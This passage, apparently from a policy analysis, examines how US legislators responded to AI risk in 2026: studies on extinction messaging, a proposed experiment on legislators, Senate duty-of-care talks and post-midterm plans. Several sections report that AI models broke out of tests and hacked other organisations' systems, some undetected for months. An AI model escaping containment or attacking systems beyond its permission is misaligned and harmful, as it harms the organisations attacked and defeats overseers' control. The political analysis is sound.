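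The title claims slightly more than the experiments can show. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could give every risk a high score, whereas a committee chair with time for one more hearing has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

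Legislative records offer indirect evidence on whether debate about extinction distracts legislators from AI's present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that Governor Newsom signed several laws on deepfakes and similar harms during that debate. He also vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill, in 2024, so efforts to address present harms did better. Critics can reply that three states have since passed frontier laws while broad protections against algorithmic discrimination collapsed. But business opposition, federal pressure and party conflict over race could explain the collapse even if talk of extinction distracted no one. The records cannot show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

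Campaigners worry that warnings of extinction may not motivate people at all. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Warnings of extinction did worst in every demographic group. The researchers also found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about chatbots and suicide appeared in August 2025. They work for advocacy and communications organisations that want stronger AI rules, so they had a practical interest in finding an effective message, but no obvious reason to want the extinction message to do badly.

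People who choose to hear the argument in full may respond differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a Harvard book talk on extinction risk in March 2026. Newcomers to the subject became more worried, while self-described experts did not change their views. The audience had chosen to come and there was no comparison group, so the results are weak evidence about the general public.

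The studies by Hoes and Gilardi and by Trippenbach and colleagues are compatible, because extinction warnings can raise concern without making people act. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about jobs and children will create demand for laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. That might happen, since California legislators have tried to add risk assessments to a chatbot law. But a legislature could also pass only a narrow chatbot law to satisfy worried parents. Both studies tested the public, so neither shows how a legislator divides limited time between a frontier safety bill and a deepfake bill.

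### An experiment on legislators

Researchers could test this by using Zelizer's method at the scale of the AI email experiment. At the start of a session, non-partisan staff in several state legislatures would offer short briefings to randomly chosen members. One group would hear about catastrophic AI risk, another about present harms such as deepfakes, and a third about both. A fourth would hear about an unrelated topic, such as road maintenance, because any briefing takes time away from other work. All the information would be real, and the researchers would publish their plan in advance.

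Researchers would then record which AI bills each member cosponsored, amended and voted for. If members briefed on catastrophe supported fewer bills on present harms than members briefed on roads, that would be evidence that concern about catastrophe crowds out concern about present harms. If members briefed on present harms became more likely to support frontier safety bills, that would be evidence for the campaigners' strategy.

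The experiment would need to be large. Suppose members normally cosponsor 10% of the bills on present harms, about the rate for veterans' bills in Zelizer's study, and the researchers want a good chance of detecting a fall to 8%. A standard calculation gives about 3,200 decisions per group, counting each member's choice on each bill as one decision. That could mean 400 members per group, each deciding on eight bills, and somewhat more in practice because the same member's decisions tend to be similar.

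A harder problem is that briefed members may influence others in the same chamber. The comparison group would then change too, and the experiment would understate the effect of the briefings. Researchers could brief whole chambers instead of individual members, but the United States has only 99 state legislative chambers, so they could detect only large effects. They would still need some chamber-level data, such as hours of hearings and the number of bills that reach a committee vote, because committee chairs control the agenda, which is where crowding out would probably happen.

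Congress, with 535 voting members in two chambers, is too small for most experiments on what changes legislators' minds. Researchers also cannot randomly assign a shock like the attack on Hugging Face, so they have to compare what legislators did before and after it.

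## Congress after the warnings of September 2026

People who prefer to wait before regulating advanced AI usually assume a warning will come in time. One arguably came in the summer of 2026. AI models broke out of tests and attacked real organisations, and less than two months later people who build such models said publicly that the technology could kill everyone. Nobody had died, so Congress still had time to respond. By early December it had passed no law on the most advanced AI, although AI had become a campaign issue and part of the contest to lead the Senate.

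### Break-ins, then a resignation

Starting in late July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On August 10, 19 House Democrats (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) asked Speaker Mike Johnson for immediate open hearings, with the heads of the largest AI companies under oath. They complained that Anthropic had failed to detect its three incidents for months. They also thought the break-ins might be "the canary in the coal mine" for something much worse.

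The warnings from inside the companies began on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that several current employees backed him up, including Samuel Marks, who wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years". The following Monday, AI-related shares fell around the world after the heads of some of the largest companies called for slower development, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report.

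Coxon described what his colleagues believed, which anyone could have learned from their earlier statements, and offered no new test result. Yet dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days, while the break-ins had led to a letter with 19 signatures. Coxon's frightening prediction, which he gave up money to make, seems to have got more attention than break-ins that had actually happened. The comparison is a little unfair, because Congress was away in August and because people who read Coxon's post had already heard about the break-ins.

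Some people on the left thought the reaction was foolish. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast, and ask why Congress doesn't simply use existing laws. It is reasonable to suspect chief executives of this motive, but it doesn't fit Coxon, who gave up his stake. Existing law also doesn't fit the break-ins well, because federal computer-crime law mainly targets people who break in on purpose, and OpenAI had not told its models to attack another company.

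### How members responded

Most members who spoke up in September took one of the four positions that legislators had already taken on AI.

| Position | Who took it | What they wanted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate harms already seen | Speaker Johnson | A House bill limited to data centres |
| Require disclosure first | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | Published safety frameworks, with state laws on AI development preempted for three years |
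| Restrict the most advanced AI before harm is proved | Senator Sanders and Representative Casar | A pause, and a ban on superintelligence |
| Restrict the most advanced AI before harm is proved | Representative Lieu | A compulsory "kill switch" |
| Hold back | President Trump and Speaker Johnson | No new rules on AI development |

Johnson's positions on data centres and extinction are compatible, since data centres were already raising electricity bills for his colleagues' constituents, while he thought the talk of extinction was overstated. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he told reporters that the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Trump called the whole issue a "hoax".

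Few members seem to have changed position. Lieu was promoting a bill from July, Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft in June, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were asking for a vote on a testing bill from 2025. Kingdon's theory predicts roughly this, that advocates will attach existing proposals to a new problem. Members' reasons also varied. In a letter to congressional leaders that Solender obtained, Hawley and Blumenthal cited the break-ins, which they said had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do to computer networks.

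Ted Cruz is the most interesting exception. In 2025 he was promoting waivers from federal rules for AI companies, but in September 2026 he was negotiating a bill that might let the government block the release of a model.

Other proposals were about procedure. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee, a panel set up for a single subject, and Lieu privately pitched the same idea to House Democratic leaders. Solender's sources said the idea had wide support. That may be because members can vote for a committee without taking a position on extinction.

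The senior Democrat on a House committee, who supported a select committee, told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. The member thought it would be a waste for staff to learn a great deal about AI when a new panel could do it for them. Ranking members usually become chairs when their party wins a majority, so this member may well chair a committee in 2027. One anonymous remark is weak evidence, but it fits the research on messages, which found that warnings of extinction mobilised people less than warnings about jobs and children.

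### The Senate talks on a duty of care

The most serious attempt at a law was in the Senate. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had been working with Amy Klobuchar on a bill that built on one they had moved through committee in the previous Congress. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was also involved. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed over how far to go, though the bill was still the most likely route to action that year.

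Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, gives the fullest account of the proposal. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

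According to Ya Libnan, negotiators were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable". Duties of care are normally vague, and a vague standard can adapt to new technology without a new act. Courts worked out what care a driver or a doctor owes over many years, by looking back at thousands of accidents. But a judge deciding whether the government may block a model would have to say what reasonable care required before anything had gone wrong.

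The negotiators also described the danger differently. Cruz said he wanted to address catastrophic risks involving "biological or nuclear threats". That left out the only danger that had already occurred, which was models escaping from tests and hacking other organisations. Klobuchar spoke more broadly of "the greatest risks posed by AI models" and wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had given advice but was outside the negotiations by mid-September, according to Roll Call. She wanted the national laboratories to test whether models could enable cyberattacks as well as weapons.

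By then the negotiators were running out of time. The House was due to meet for four more days before the November 3 election, and Rozen expected the Senate to be in Washington for about three weeks. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he saw no solution ready for a vote. Thune said he would see whether his bill "gets any traction".

On September 16, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a smaller bill on a kill switch that companies, rather than the government, would control. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Kennedy thought a larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably afterwards too, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

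The Senate's bipartisan talks on AI safety had stopped by September 29. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that Cruz and Klobuchar both ruled out committee action before the election. Cruz said they did not have bipartisan agreement, so the committee could consider a bill only in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said.

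### A blocked bill and a voluntary accord

Cruz also blocked a bill that would have required 45 days' access to a new model before its release, a much milder measure than a pause and closer to the Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme. A rule that binds every American developer would hardly change their positions relative to one another, even though 45 days is a long time in this industry. Its main drawback would be shortening their lead over China by up to 45 days, a small loss if the lead is a year but a large one if it is two months.

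The companies meanwhile agreed to a voluntary safety accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". A company that breaks it faces little beyond embarrassment unless the Federal Trade Commission treats the breach as deception. Still, opponents of legislation could cite the accord. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican who disagreed with Trump's "hoax" remark, wanted the industry to regulate itself first, after which Congress "could codify some of" its rules. The plan is coherent if Congress does return to the subject. California's legislature did something similar when it wrote companies' own safety frameworks into SB 53.

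On September 28, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" bill on the electricity costs of AI as the only action Congress could plausibly take before the election. Theories of legislative attention predict that harms with identifiable victims come first, and Congress was still closer to acting on electricity costs than on extinction, although insiders were warning of extinction that same month. Households can see the harm on their electricity bills, and regulators have set electricity prices for more than a century.

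### After the midterms

Democrats won majorities in both chambers on November 3. They could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a November 19 letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026). *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

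That is a striking change from the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey, in which AI ranked low among people's worries. But the exit-poll figure combines two subjects, so someone angry about a data centre's effect on the local water supply would have given the same answer as someone afraid of extinction. Still, the figure shows that members who ignore AI now take some electoral risk.

AI then became part of the contest for Senate majority leader. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer, told reporters that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). He wants compulsory safeguards, legal liability for developers, and new procedures to keep companies from stalling bills indefinitely. John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked both candidates for a plan they could start on their first day. He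 wanted independent evaluation of models and suggested Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement. Such a ban would go further than anything the Senate negotiators were discussing in September. He also proposed a select committee, as Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

*Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) describes the three steps Van Hollen proposed in reply. He would bring existing bipartisan bills to the floor, create a joint committee of both chambers, and strengthen the committees that already oversee AI. The last two are in tension because a new committee takes work and attention from the existing ones. Some House members had already bristled at Lieu's proposal for that reason.

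The effect of an AI committee would depend on its powers. The House set up a select committee on the climate crisis in 2019 that could hold hearings and make recommendations but not send a bill to the floor. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946, could write legislation, and it dominated nuclear policy for years. It was also at the centre of the friendly circle that Baumgartner and Jones describe, and Congress abolished it in 1977 after critics came to see it as too close to the industry. An AI committee without the power to write bills might only add hearings, and one with that power could end up protecting the companies it oversees.

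By late November, House members had rival plans of their own, though their disagreements predated the warnings. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as split between compromise with Republicans and sweeping regulation, and reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the Obernolte–Trahan draft. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, pointed to Trahan's work in September as an example of what his party was doing, but had not decided whether to create a select committee. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio was planning one "mega" data centre bill for 2027, covering electricity costs, water use and secrecy, according to Broadband Breakfast. Newly elected Democrats were preparing many more proposals, according to *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026).

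In the lame-duck session, the AI measure with the best route to passage was a set of limits on chip exports, which members pursued through the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so provisions attached to it do not need separate floor time. Export limits also appeal to people reluctant to regulate American companies, because they restrict China instead. In early December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that people had smuggled his company's high-powered chips to China. Limits on chip exports might slow a foreign rival, but they do not address the risk of an American model escaping from a test.

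On December 4, the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reported that Democrats were about to take over Congress and thought AI's rapid growth demanded action. Any bill not passed when the current Congress ends in early January dies, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

### Why the opening did not produce a law

The short calendar is the most obvious explanation, and several reporters predicted in mid-September that it would prevent action. Shutt (2026), in *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI*, noted that both chambers would be away until mid-November. But Congress can move quickly when its leaders and the president want a bill, as in June 2022, when it passed its first major gun law in decades about a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. In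 2026 Johnson set the House's schedule and chose not to extend it. The calendar explains why nothing passed before November 3, but Congress then had several more weeks in the lame-duck session and still had not passed a law on frontier AI by December.

The lack of an agreed draft explains more. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, and each had supporters who preferred it to the others. Kingdon argues that a policy window can be used only if enough people already accept a proposal. Thune and Klobuchar had an older bill to build on, but the duty of care and the power to block a release were the hardest parts to agree on, and negotiators were still debating them when alarm peaked.

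Trump's opposition gave Republican senators less reason to agree to a bill. On September 14 he said existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he would not sign new rules. A Republican who voted for the bill could then have annoyed the president and some donors without getting a law. Even so, Thune kept negotiating and Tillis contradicted Trump in public. But Roll Call reports that Senate Republicans barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch on September 15, a week after Coxon's post.

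Preempting state laws was a separate problem. Many Republicans and companies wanted a single national rule in return for accepting federal oversight. Cantwell opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak, and some safety advocates disliked the Obernolte–Trahan bill for the same reason. A stricter federal rule might have won them over, but it would have given Johnson and Trump more to object to.

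The bills also gave power to different departments. Hawley and Blumenthal chose Energy, Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security, and the Senate negotiators were considering Commerce, as were Obernolte and Trahan. Trahan wanted the work done in the open and not "buried inside the national security apparatus". Sanders and Casar wanted a new department. Different committees oversee different departments, so the choice would also determine which members of Congress had influence over AI.

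One episode can't show which obstacle mattered most. White House opposition is probably the strongest candidate, because it discouraged members from settling the other disputes and would have remained even if they had settled them. But the Senate stalled on disagreements between its own negotiators, before any bill had reached the president.

### Did the warnings work slowly?

Another reading is that three months is too soon to judge. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act almost 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act took even longer. Seventeen months after Coxon's post would be February 2028. On this view, the warnings set the agenda of the next Congress, and the lack of a law by December 2026 is only weak evidence that they failed.

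There is good evidence that the agenda changed. In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development, though perhaps not quickly. Two months later, candidates for Senate leader were competing over who would regulate it. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to set guardrails quickly. Sanders told CNN that his colleagues were "beginning to wake up", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), which also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI.

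It is harder to show that the warnings caused the change. In June, before the break-ins and Coxon's resignation, House Democrats already had a panel preparing AI policies in case they won a majority. Voters had other reasons to elect Democrats, and electricity bills would have kept data centres in the campaign anyway. The warnings may have moved AI up an existing list of priorities.

Congress's last burst of interest in AI is also a reason to doubt that it will pass a broad AI law. After ChatGPT came out, Schumer, then majority leader, held a series of meetings with company heads and other experts in 2023 and sought support from both parties, but no such law followed. Hickok and Rotenberg blame his decision to do much of the work behind closed doors. Openness would have helped outsiders judge the advice, but it probably would not have been enough to get a law passed, since members argued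 about AI in public for weeks in 2026 and still passed nothing.

### What 2027 could show

Any bill in 2027 will still face the Senate's 60-vote rule and a possible veto. With 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republicans to bring a bill to a vote and 11 to override a veto, along with two-thirds of the House. That makes an ambitious standalone bill unlikely unless Trump changes his mind. Congress could instead attach an AI provision to the next defence bill. Trump can't be sure of stopping that, because Congress overrode his veto of a defence bill on January 1, 2021, weeks before his first term ended.

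Committee chairs don't need the president to call the hearings that Casar and colleagues asked for in August or to subpoena companies' records of the break-ins. Smith expects tougher oversight even though the states' patchwork of laws will survive. Hearings alone would not show whether the warnings mattered, because a new majority that opposes the president would probably investigate AI companies anyway.

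The content of the bills would be better evidence of whether the warnings changed Congress. The June draft proposed audits and published frameworks, while the powers to demand proof of reasonable care and to block a release appeared in the Senate talks that followed the break-ins. If the bills that committees approve in 2027 include those powers, the events of that summer probably changed what Congress was willing to consider. If committees instead approve the June ideas and Landsman's data centre bill, the warnings added little beyond a few weeks of urgency.

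Whether Thune and Cruz keep working on a duty of care from the minority will matter too. They negotiated while their party controlled the Senate and had to answer for its inaction. If they continue without a new scare, they were probably persuaded that the danger is real. If they stop, they may mainly have been trying to limit the political damage from a month of bad news.

All of this assumes that nothing worse happens first. Another serious incident in 2027 could lead Congress to pass a law within weeks, and it would then be almost impossible to tell how much the warnings of 2026 had contributed.
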